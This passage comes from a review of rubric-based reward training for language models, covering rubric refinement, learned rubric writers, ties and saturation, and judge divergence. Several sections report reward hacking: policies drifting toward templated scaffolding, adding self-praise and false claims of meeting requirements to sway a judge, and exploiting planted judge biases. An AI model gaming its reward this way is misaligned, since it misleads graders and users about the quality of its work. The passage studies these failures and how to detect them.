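| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
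| Refined on 4 great, varied pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

The numbers are win rates in percent, so every policy still lost to Qwen3-8B more often than it won. On the filtered prompts, which the researchers picked by hand, refinement raised the win rate from 31.3 to 39.7 percent. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about two points, so that gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point advantage from using varied answers instead of four pairs from a single model could easily be due to chance.

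The initial rubrics did worse than imitation on two of the four sets. The rubric refined on one pair of great answers offers the fairest comparison with imitation, because both methods used two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt. That rubric leads by less than a point on the filtered prompts and in health, by 3.5 points on the LMArena prompts and by 16 in finance. Outside finance, most of the rubrics' advantage over imitation therefore depends on further rounds of refinement and more answers.

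Rubrics also needed repeated refinement to outperform reward models. In health, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of the base policy's own answers. The resulting policy won 26.8 percent of comparisons, more than with the initial rubrics and level with the rubric refined on one great pair. Adding pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7 percent, close to the 31.4 percent for four great pairs, but did not raise the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other groups have trained reward models on far more data, up to 20 million samples.

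GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which answers won. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers deliberately used one model to stand in for true preferences, so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the final judge would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. HealthBench offers a partial check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. For the filtered set, the researchers also left out creative writing and other prompts without an objectively better answer.

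To test the explanation behind these gains, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which answer in a pair was better. On pairs from Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3 percent. Refining the rubrics on four great pairs raised agreement to 49.2 percent, and refining them on four varied pairs raised it to 47.9 percent. On weaker pairs from the base model, agreement rose only from 66.2 percent to between 68.9 and 69.8 percent.

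Even the best of these rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs, while random guessing would agree on about half. Agreement is this low because ties count as errors. A refined rubric has more ways to separate two answers, so agreement would rise even if the new criteria broke ties at random. Without the number of ties, we can't tell how much of the nine-point gain reflects better judgment. Using varied answers also produced slightly lower agreement on strong pairs but slightly better policies, so this measure does not predict every difference in training.

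The longer training runs in health and finance are more direct evidence that refinement delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, the win rate and the benchmark score peaked early and then dropped quickly. With varied, repeatedly refined rubrics, both stayed high until late in training and then declined.

### Refinement at a larger scale

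In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts. Several models each write a rubric using a reference answer and a set of general principles, and another step merges the rubrics. A model then compares two top-scoring answers and adds criteria for what separates an exceptional answer from an excellent one. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an edge case efficiently. Rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30 criteria, and even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models trained in the study, gets only about 60% of the available points.

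Qwen3-14B-Base was trained in two stages, first on answers selected by rubric score and then with the rubrics as rewards. Its score on Arena-Hard V2, where a language model compares answers, rose from 5.2 to 74.4, and its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 72.5 and 67.2 on the same tests. But the trained model scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5, so its HealthBench result probably reflects training for rubrics more than general medical ability.

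A narrower test kept the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues but replaced their rubrics with ones from the new pipeline. The HealthBench rubric score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, a large improvement. But the test doesn't show how much comparing answers contributed, because the new rubrics also differ from the old ones in who wrote them, their length and their use of several models.

### Learning to write criteria from preference data

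Refining each rubric with a leading model is expensive and relies on that model's judgments of quality. An alternative is to start from pairs of answers that already have a preference label. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and has it write criteria that explain the preference. The model writes "hard rules" for explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and "principles" for broader qualities, such as sound reasoning. It then uses the rubric to judge the pair, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label.

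A useless rubric can pass this check if the judge recognizes the better answer without help. Also, for the medical and scientific prompts, reward models rather than humans ranked the candidate answers, so those criteria explain the choices of the kind of model that rubrics are supposed to improve on.

The researchers used the data to train a small model that writes rubrics and another that applies them, together called Rubric-RM. Rubric-RM compares two answers and picks the better one instead of grading each separately. With 8 billion parameters, it agreed with the labels in a set of reward-model benchmarks 68.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.7 percent for the best competing model of similar size.

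Rubric-RM trains its rubric writer and judge separately. Rubric-ARM, introduced by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains them in turn, each using the other's output. While the writer is frozen, the judge is rewarded for choosing the answer labelled as better. While the judge is frozen, the writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to that answer. The writer receives only the prompt, so it has to predict which differences between answers will matter.

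The order of the two phases matters because an untrained judge gives the writer a noisy signal. Training the judge first gave 74.8 percent average agreement, compared with 72.4 percent for the reverse order and 70.1 percent for Rubric-RM on the same tests. In one test, the user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one answer discusses only real wars. Rubric-ARM wrote a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars and chose the right answer, while a rival judge preferred the longer, irrelevant one.

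Rubric-ARROW, by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), also alternates between writer and judge but grades each answer separately. To reduce ties, it scores each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", rather than as a yes-or-no verdict. In training, the judge receives a reward when a preferred answer's score exceeds the average score of the rejected one. Average agreement was 73.1 percent, slightly below Rubric-ARM's.

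Each system then supplied preferences for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, the same set-up Viswanathan and colleagues had used to compare checklists with reward models. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks.

| How the pairs were ranked | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
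| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 57.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 53.5 | 49.1 | 45.7 |

On AlpacaEval, where checklists had scored far below the Skywork reward model, all three systems that learn from preference pairs roughly match or beat it, even after the correction for length. This fits the idea that comparisons reveal qualities that the prompt doesn't mention. The results don't isolate the effect of comparisons, though, because these systems also use trained judges, and several scores come from earlier papers whose training data and evaluation may differ.

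### Comparing answers or grading them separately

Comparisons can also replace the grading itself. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object that separate grades have to mean the same thing across prompts, criteria and calls to the judge, which is hard to ensure when nobody can say what an essay worth 0.7 looks like. A rubric written in advance also can't anticipate which qualities will distinguish two particular essays. Their judge, an ordinary language model with no extra training, first identifies the differences between two answers. It then writes weighted criteria for that pair, guided by a fixed set of principles, and gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). With K criteria and weights w, the result is

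s = (w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

GRPO needs one reward per response, and comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead choose one response at random as an anchor and compare the other 15 with it. Programs separately check requirements such as length or format. Jia and colleagues report the best results on four reward-model benchmarks and steady gains when the system replaces a reward model in policy training.

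The anchor makes comparison practical, but it weakens the argument from calibration because the criteria depend on the pair. The judge may compare one response with the anchor on accuracy and another on tone, yet GRPO treats the two scores as points on the same scale.

Direct evidence that comparison works better is mixed. Jiang and colleagues tested the same prompted models, without any training, on both pairwise comparison and separate grading. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged, agreement with preference labels averaged 71.3 percent for pairwise comparison and 42.1 percent for separate grading. When Qwen3-8B filled both roles, the gap was only 1.6 points, 58.9 percent against 57.3. The tests mostly offer two choices, so an average as low as 42.1 percent suggests that ties counted as errors.

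Ties are common with yes-or-no criteria. In another experiment, 140 of 488 pairs on InfoBench and 115 of 444 on IFBench were tied. Scoring by probability resolved 98 of the InfoBench ties correctly, compared with 63 for random scores. On IFBench it resolved 68 correctly, compared with 67 for random scores, so the judge's confidence was hardly better than chance at breaking ties there, although it preserved most of the decisions that were already correct.

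Separate grades worked well as a training reward. With GRPO, Rubric-ARROW brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 50.9 on AlpacaEval and 49.3 after the correction for length. The pairwise Rubric-ARM reached 56.2 and 44.8 in its own paper, so its raw win rate was higher but fell more after the correction. Jiang and colleagues also had several reward systems pick the best of an increasing number of answers to 100 prompts, and a leading language model scored the picks. Beyond eight candidates, the scores fell for Rubric-RM and Skywork but kept rising for Rubric-ARROW.

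### A reply in favour of criteria from the task

In October 2026, Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang argued against drawing criteria from comparisons between answers, the approach used in OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW, which they had worked on. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) write that comparing two answers can miss any requirement that both meet or both violate. If the user asks for Spanish and both answers are in Spanish, the language does not explain why one is better, so the rubric may never mention it.

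Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, writes hard rules and principles by reasoning about the instruction alone. Its judge then grades each response separately and can run short Python programs to check anything countable. The reward is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so a high score on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. Training still used preference labels, because Liu and Wang trained ReVeR on a stronger model's rubrics and verdicts and kept only those that scored the preferred answer higher.

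One test prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote practically the same rule. ReVeR counted the letters and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's criterion was fine, but its judge could only read the responses and chose the wrong one in every run.

The better version of ReVeR agreed with preference labels 69.1 percent of the time across eleven tests, compared with 66.3 percent for Rubric-ARM, which has twice as many parameters. ReVeR's lead comes entirely from the four tests of instruction following, where it averages 69.1 percent and Rubric-ARM 57.3. On the other seven, Rubric-ARM leads by 71.5 to 69.2. In the comparison between checklists and reward models, too, one method led on instruction following and the other led elsewhere.

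Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using Rubric-ARM as the reward. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but correcting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the share of prompts on which the model met every condition fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and 56 included an explicit claim to have met the requirements, up from 1. Such claims may influence a judge that only reads the response, but they don't affect programmatic checks such as word counts.

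This is a clear case of a language model's preference rising while a checkable form of quality falls. It is weaker evidence against pairwise comparison itself, because Rubric-RM also compares pairs without tools, and training with it improved the IFEval score and produced 17 such endings and one explicit claim. Xu and colleagues also had not seen the problem when they trained the same model with GRPO and Rubric-ARM, and the strict IFEval score rose from 72.5 to 76.2 in their run. The details of training evidently matter. Even in the failed run, the style-corrected Arena-Hard score was slightly higher than with either version of ReVeR (55.6 against 52.5 and 54.6).

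The new measurements also cast doubt on some earlier gains. Xu and colleagues reported that DPO with Rubric-ARM raised the style-controlled Arena-Hard score from 42.8 to 59.5, but they copied the 42.8 from another paper. Liu and Wang measured the untrained model at 53.1 and a DPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM at 53.4.

Their last experiment tests the central trade-off. They trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it only if its rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. They compared its criteria with rubrics that experts had written from the instructions alone, a standard that favours criteria drawn from the task. Agreement with the expert rubrics, measured by F1 (which combines the share of expert criteria found with the share of generated criteria that match), fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts. The writer dropped some explicit requirements,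 such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy. Ties became rarer, and average agreement with preference labels rose by one point.

Under such a rubric, a policy could switch to English without losing reward, which is the danger Liu and Wang describe. Yet the policies trained with the less faithful rubrics were not clearly worse. Across instruction-following and Arena-Hard scores, they averaged 0.8 points higher with GRPO and 0.5 points lower with DPO.

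## The case that a fixed rubric stops being a useful reward

Even Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics only delayed over-optimization. Some researchers think the problem is that the criteria are fixed before training. A rubric can only distinguish between the kinds of answers its author anticipated, but training keeps shifting the policy's answers toward whatever the rubric rewards.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that keeping a rubric fixed is itself a weakness. A fixed criterion is worth the same points at every step, so once the policy finds a shortcut to meeting it, every later update reinforces the shortcut. Generic criteria make this worse because they recur across prompts. If thousands of rubrics reward a well-organized answer, a policy that opens every response with a tidy bulleted summary earns those points each time, whatever the rest contains.

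Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models for writing and role-play. Their paper, *EvoRS*, lists three ways a fixed reward can fail as the policy changes. The reward may stop distinguishing between responses to the same prompt, it may fail to cover kinds of response that appear only during training, or the policy may learn to hack it.

### Three kinds of plateau

Researchers use "plateau" to describe three situations: the reward levels off, the reward keeps rising while quality as measured by a reference judge stays flat, or the reward keeps rising while that quality falls.

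When the reward levels off, the policy has little left to learn from, and further training mostly wastes computing time. When the reward keeps rising but the reference score levels off, the reported progress isn't real, but the answers get no worse. When the reference score falls, each further training step makes the answers worse. A developer can detect a flat reward in the training log, but can't tell from a rising reward whether the answers are getting better, staying the same or getting worse.

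### When every response gets full marks

The acidosis rubric shows how saturation stops training. Suppose all four responses now give the right dose, show the calculation, mention the severity and warn about overcorrection. Each earns 2.9 points out of 2.9, so every reward is 1 and the mean is 1. The standard deviation is 0, and implementations add a small constant ε to it to avoid dividing by zero. Each response's advantage is then

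(1 − 1) / (0 + ε) = 0

Even if one response is far clearer than the others, the prompt contributes nothing to the update except any penalty for drifting from the reference model. The same happens if all four responses omit the remark about severity, because they all earn 0.90. A criterion gives the policy no training signal when every response meets it or when none does.

Under simple assumptions, saturation starts late and then spreads fast. With 16 responses per prompt and 7 criteria, about the numbers Gunjal and colleagues used, every response gets full marks only if all 112 verdicts are favourable. If the policy meets each criterion 95 percent of the time, independently, this happens on 0.3 percent of prompts. At 99 percent it happens on 32 percent of prompts, and at 99.9 percent on 89 percent. Real verdicts are not independent because some prompts are much easier than others, and the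 easy ones saturate long before the rest.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. At five checkpoints, they sampled responses to the same 100 prompts and counted the groups in which every response received the same reward.

| Training step | Groups with identical rewards | Rubrics in a valid format |
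|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

The policy was also barely improving by then, with its average score on five benchmarks rising from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. But only the last checkpoint provides evidence of growing saturation, and the first four readings show no trend. Fewer rubrics were in a valid format at the last checkpoint, so worse rubrics may have caused some of the extra ties. With 100 prompts, a rate near 30 percent also has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

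A second run, using a system that switches to rewriting rubrics when rewards saturate, gave a much larger sample. In 24.5 percent of its 32,653 groups of eight responses, all eight received the same reward. The judge gave every response at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5 percent of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 percent. Almost all ties therefore came from responses that the judge scored highly, rather than from criteria too hard for the policy.

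Much of the saturation was there almost from the start, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' interpretation that a fixed rubric loses its power to discriminate as the policy improves. The share of tied groups was 24.2 percent around step 50 and 22.4 percent around step 700, and the share of groups in which every response scored at least 0.8 was already 74 percent at step 50. Only the average spread of rewards within a group shrank steadily, from 0.073 to 0.064. The early saturation suggests easy criteria or a lenient judge (the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, far smaller than the policy). Both runs also updated their rubrics, so they don't show what happens with a fixed one, though they do show that about a quarter of the sampled groups can be wasted even when the rubrics change.

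### What averaging hides

Rewards can also tie when no criterion is saturated. Suppose one response is accurate but incomplete, and another is complete but inaccurate. If accuracy and completeness have equal weight, both responses earn 0.5 and both advantages are zero, even though the judge scored the responses differently on each criterion.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, measured this loss on HealthBench, whose criteria fall into five classes. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B, had Qwen3-32B grade them, and calculated the variance of the rewards within each set of 16. The variance was 0.10 for the usual weighted average of all criteria, 0.18 for completeness alone, and from 0.16 (communication quality) to 0.20 (instruction following and context awareness) for the other classes.

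A short derivation predicts the direction of this result. Assume that each class reward has variance σ² and that no two classes have a correlation above ρ. If βₘ is the share of the total weight that belongs to class m, the variance of the overall reward R is bounded by

Var(R) ≤ σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)(β₁² + … + β_M²)]

which is below σ² whenever ρ is less than 1. With five equally weighted classes, each with a variance of 0.18, a correlation of 0.44 between every pair would give the measured 0.10.

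It is less clear how much this harms training. If averaging shrinks every deviation by a quarter, GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the effect. The loss matters when averaging produces an exact tie, or leaves differences so small that the judge's mistakes outweigh them. Some of the extra variance within classes also arises because a class with only one criterion can only score 0 or 1, which makes large swings likely, and some of those swings will be judging errors that an average would smooth out. Lan and colleagues did get slightly higher HealthBench scores by training on one class at a time, as graded by the training judge. But they measured the variances on a model that was not being trained, so the results are evidence of a drawback that averaging has from the first step, not evidence that a rubric gets worse with use.

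### The training judge and the reference judge part ways

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that a reward can get worse with use, from runs of the ordinary method that served as a baseline for their own. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers against physicians' criteria that had not appeared in training.

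Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing, to 72 percent.

The fall was much steeper in science. Yang and colleagues tested the policy on 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, after removing those that also appeared in the training data. The reference score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46 percent at step 600.

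They repeated both runs with smaller models. In the table, all scores are percentages, and every column except the peak gives an average over steps 400 to 600. Each test score for the training judge is the reference score plus the published gap between the two judges.

| Domain and model | Reference score at its peak | Later reference score | Training judge's score on the same test | Reward on training prompts |
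|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 96.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 66.3 | 97.2 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 87.6 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 82.5 | 92.7 |

The training judge rated the 4-billion-parameter policy slightly above the 8-billion one in both domains. The reference judge scored the smaller policy 5 points below the larger one in medicine and almost 9 points below it in science. So late in training, the scores used as the reward no longer distinguished the better policy from the worse one.

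Part of the medical declines of 3 to 5 points is luck, because each peak is the best of about 30 readings and is compared with a later average. The medical reference scores may therefore have leveled off rather than fallen. The science declines of 16 to 22 points are too large for luck to explain.

The last column shows that the reward on training prompts was also close to its maximum, so the reference score can fall while the reward stays nearly flat in the same run. The two may be connected, because GRPO magnifies the few differences that remain between responses that score near the maximum, and many of those differences may be the judge's mistakes. This is a conjecture that the published curves can't confirm.

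Late in training, the policy's responses consisted largely of scaffolding, such as repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late response in the science run also hit the length limit, so part of the fall in science may come from answers that were cut off. Those answers are still worse, but a length penalty might have prevented some of the damage without changing the rest of the rubric.

### Why a constant bias cannot explain it

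A gap between two judges' scores proves little by itself. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with another copy of Qwen3-4B as the judge, and the trained model scored 0.85 with that judge and 0.63 with Qwen3-32B. The smaller judge may just be more lenient, so Yang and colleagues look only at how the two curves move, not at the size of the gap.

Let q(t) be the true quality of the policy's responses at step t. Suppose the training judge always adds a bias b and the reference judge always adds a bias a. The two scores are

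training judge: q(t) + b
reference judge: q(t) + a

The two curves always differ by b − a, and both rise and fall with q(t). They would still rise and fall together if a judge stretched or compressed the scale. So if one curve rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must be changing as the responses change, or the judges must be measuring different qualities.

The argument doesn't establish which judge is at fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might be biased against long, heavily formatted answers, and its score would then fall as the policy drifted toward them, even if physicians thought the answers were as good as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a bias, but they cite the templates and length of the late responses as signs that quality really did decline. This is persuasive for science but less so for the small drop in medicine. The scores could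 also diverge without either judge making an error, because quality has more than one dimension. If one judge gives more credit for coverage and the other for precision, their scores will diverge when the policy trades precision for coverage.

The results show that the two judges came to disagree as training went on, though each baseline curve comes from a single run. People would probably prefer the answer from step 240, but this is an inference, because no person compared the early answers with the late ones.

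### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

An experimenter who builds the flaw into the judge knows in advance what exploitation will look like. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a training environment called CHERRL. One judge grades each response against the rubric, which gives a clean reward. Another checks only for a chosen feature, and if the response has it, the policy receives a bonus of 0.5:

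training reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

A response that has the feature and a clean reward of 0.6 therefore receives 1.1, more than a perfect response without the feature. The four features were certain words, a fixed output format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. For each feature, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health, and used Qwen3.5-27B in both judging roles.

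The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In those runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues mark the start of hacking as the step where the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

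| Bias in the judge | Instructions: start of hacking | IFBench score | Health: start of hacking | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | step 116 | 27.3 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | no hacking | – | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Fixed format | step 301 | 27.3 | no hacking | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 | step 460 | 36.1 |

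IFBench tests instructions that a program can check, so its scores do not depend on a judge. All three policies that exploited a bias scored lower on it than the untrained model. On HealthBench, which a language model grades, all three scored lower than the policy trained with the clean reward, but only the self-praise policy scored lower than the untrained model.

How soon the policy began to exploit a feature depended on how often that feature already appeared in successful responses. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps. For the three biases that the policy exploited by step 116, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09, so ordinary training neither encouraged nor discouraged the feature much. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and 0.57. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, so the clean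 reward initially pushed the policy away from it. Yet it did the most damage on both tasks once the policy adopted it. A run that looks sound for 400 steps may therefore still learn its most damaging shortcut later.

Model-judged win rates didn't reliably reveal the problem. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained with the clean reward (10.5 versus 8.5), even though it scored nearly 10 points lower on IFBench.

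CHERRL shows that a policy can find a stable flaw without being told about it, and that its real ability declines when it does. It can't show how common this is, because few real judges would value a stock phrase at half of a perfect score. The policy found the biases in the same order when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0. The experiment only partly supports the case against fixed rubrics, because the flaw was in the judge, and a judge that rewards self-praise would keep rewarding it under new criteria.

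### Is it enough to stop early?

If quality peaks at step 240, a developer could stop training there. The training log already records the share of tied groups, which gives the necessary warning when a reward levels off. The medical run of Yang and colleagues shows what a developer would have seen in the harder case, where the reward does not level off.

The reference score peaked at step 240, but at that point it was only a new best, and it takes several later readings to recognize a peak. No other signal showed the peak. The training judge's score on HealthBench-Hard kept rising until the end of the run, and the reward on training prompts later averaged 98 percent. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, ended up low, but Yang and colleagues place the collapse onto templates between steps 300 and 600, after the peak.

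So the developer has to keep old checkpoints, pay for a reference judge and go back to the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every training response but affordable for a test every 20 steps. Returning to the best checkpoint also avoids most of the damage. When Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some criteria during training, the 8-billion-parameter model's best reference score rose by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science.

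An easier way to get warnings may be to search training logs for shortcuts. Wang and colleagues built an agent that does this without access to the clean reward. Its best version dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average across the six runs, while simpler monitors that read responses one step at a time missed the hacking in three of them. But the agent compares early responses with late ones, so it too can detect hacking only after some of the decline has happened, and each log contained only one planted shortcut.

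A single stopping point is also a compromise when a policy trains on many kinds of prompt. In CHERRL, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A developer who stopped before the earliest hacking began would lose most of the useful training on the other kinds of prompt.

Early stopping does not raise the peak score, and critics of fixed rubrics object mainly to how low that peak is. At its best, the medical policy earned 31.2 percent of the available points from the reference judge, and further training on the same rewards did not improve on that. The model must account for some of this limit, since the peak rose from 19.8 percent with 1.7 billion parameters to 31.2 percent with 8 billion. The critics' case depends on how many of the remaining points a different reward could recover.

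## Do people prefer the answers that rubric training produces?

The medical policy's peak score of 31.2 percent came from a language model, and a low grade doesn't show that people disliked the answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had experts choose between a model's answers from before and after rubric training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between what two rubric methods produced. Other studies measure whether rubrics pick out answers that people have already labelled as better, which reveals less about training.

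### Experts compare research plans

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans. Each prompt gives a research goal and its constraints. One goal is to design a fully automatic method for improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The model has to propose a plan that a researcher could follow.

Llama-4-Maverick drafted up to three goals from each published paper, and gave each goal a rubric of 15 criteria and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut each rubric to ten criteria and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. In the documentation example, half the criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as automation, and the rest cover things not in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

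The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters, and the training judge was a frozen copy of the same model. This can work because the judge is given the rubric and the summary of the paper's solution, which the policy lacks. For each criterion, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, and the criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. The guidelines include requirements for specific detail, no overlooked flaws and no unnecessary effort.

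The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words, so even a plan that meets every criterion scores 0 if it is too long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs. They trained with GRPO and stopped at step 100, because rubric grades from Claude-4-Sonnet stopped keeping pace with the training judge's at about step 120. The human test therefore used a checkpoint from before the two judges' grades diverged.

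For that test, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. The experts compared the trained model's plan with the untrained model's plan for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment, or 225 hours in all. They rated both plans from 1 to 10 on how useful each would be to an average graduate student carrying it out. They read the rubric only after rating the plans and were told not to change their ratings, so their preferences are not just rubric scores.

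After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

| Question to the experts | Share favouring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity of what to do | 43.7% |
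| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The overall figure has a margin of error of 5.3 points. The paper's abstract describes it as a share of goals, but the results section describes it as a share of annotations, or single expert judgments. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 goals to 2, which is about what the overall figure of 70 percent implies. If each expert independently picked the trained plan with probability 0.7, all three would pick it on 0.7³, or 34 percent, of goals and reject it on 0.3³, or 3 percent. Leaving ties aside, the experts agreed about particular goals hardly more often than they would by chance. The result is good evidence that the trained plans are better on average, but it gives little indication of which plan is better for any one goal.

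The experts also found the trained model's plans less clear and more complicated. In their comments, they described the untrained model's plans as simpler but said they were often vague or broke an explicit constraint. Goel and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training judge, whose grades for efficiency rose during training while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell.

The rubrics may also have contributed. In a smaller experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, language models compared plans from the full method with plans from a policy trained on the general guidelines alone. They rated the full method's plans better overall in 63 percent of comparisons but more feasible in only 16 percent. A list of ten things that a plan must do rewards adding steps, and little apart from the efficiency guideline discourages it.

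The experts' choices show that this training was better than no training. The experts saw no plans from a policy trained on a different reward, such as an overall score, so we can't tell from their choices whether rubrics were better. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4 percent for research outcomes is a prediction.

### A 70 percent win rate and a six-point gain

After comparing the plans, the experts graded each one on the ten criteria. The untrained model's plans met 73.8 percent of the criteria (±2.9 points), and the trained model's met 79.8 percent (±2.5 points). This six-point gain seems small beside a 70 percent win rate, which could mean that the experts mostly valued things outside the rubric.

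Much of the contrast comes from how the two results are expressed. A win rate measures how often one plan is better, not by how much, so a small but fairly regular advantage can produce a high win rate. The experts' usefulness ratings, which do measure the size of the advantage, rose on average from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The average for criteria met rose from 73.8 to 79.8. Both increases are about 8 percent.

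This doesn't prove that the extra criteria caused the preference. Six percentage points on a ten-item list is 0.6 of a criterion per plan, so in many pairs the two plans probably met nearly the same number. Goel and colleagues report that the experts graded leniently, passing a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, despite instructions to be strict. Scores graded this way don't show whether one plan handled a criterion better than the other when both addressed it.

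Experts may therefore prefer the trained plans partly because those plans handle the same criteria better. They may also be responding to qualities the rubric omits, or to an impression of thoroughness that would fade once someone tried to run the experiments. The published averages can't separate these explanations, but one could check whether experts still favoured the trained plan in pairs where both plans met the same criteria.

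The experts rated 84 percent of the rubric criteria as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. This supports the choice of criteria, but a rubric can contain only necessary criteria and still leave out something important.

### Students compare video scripts

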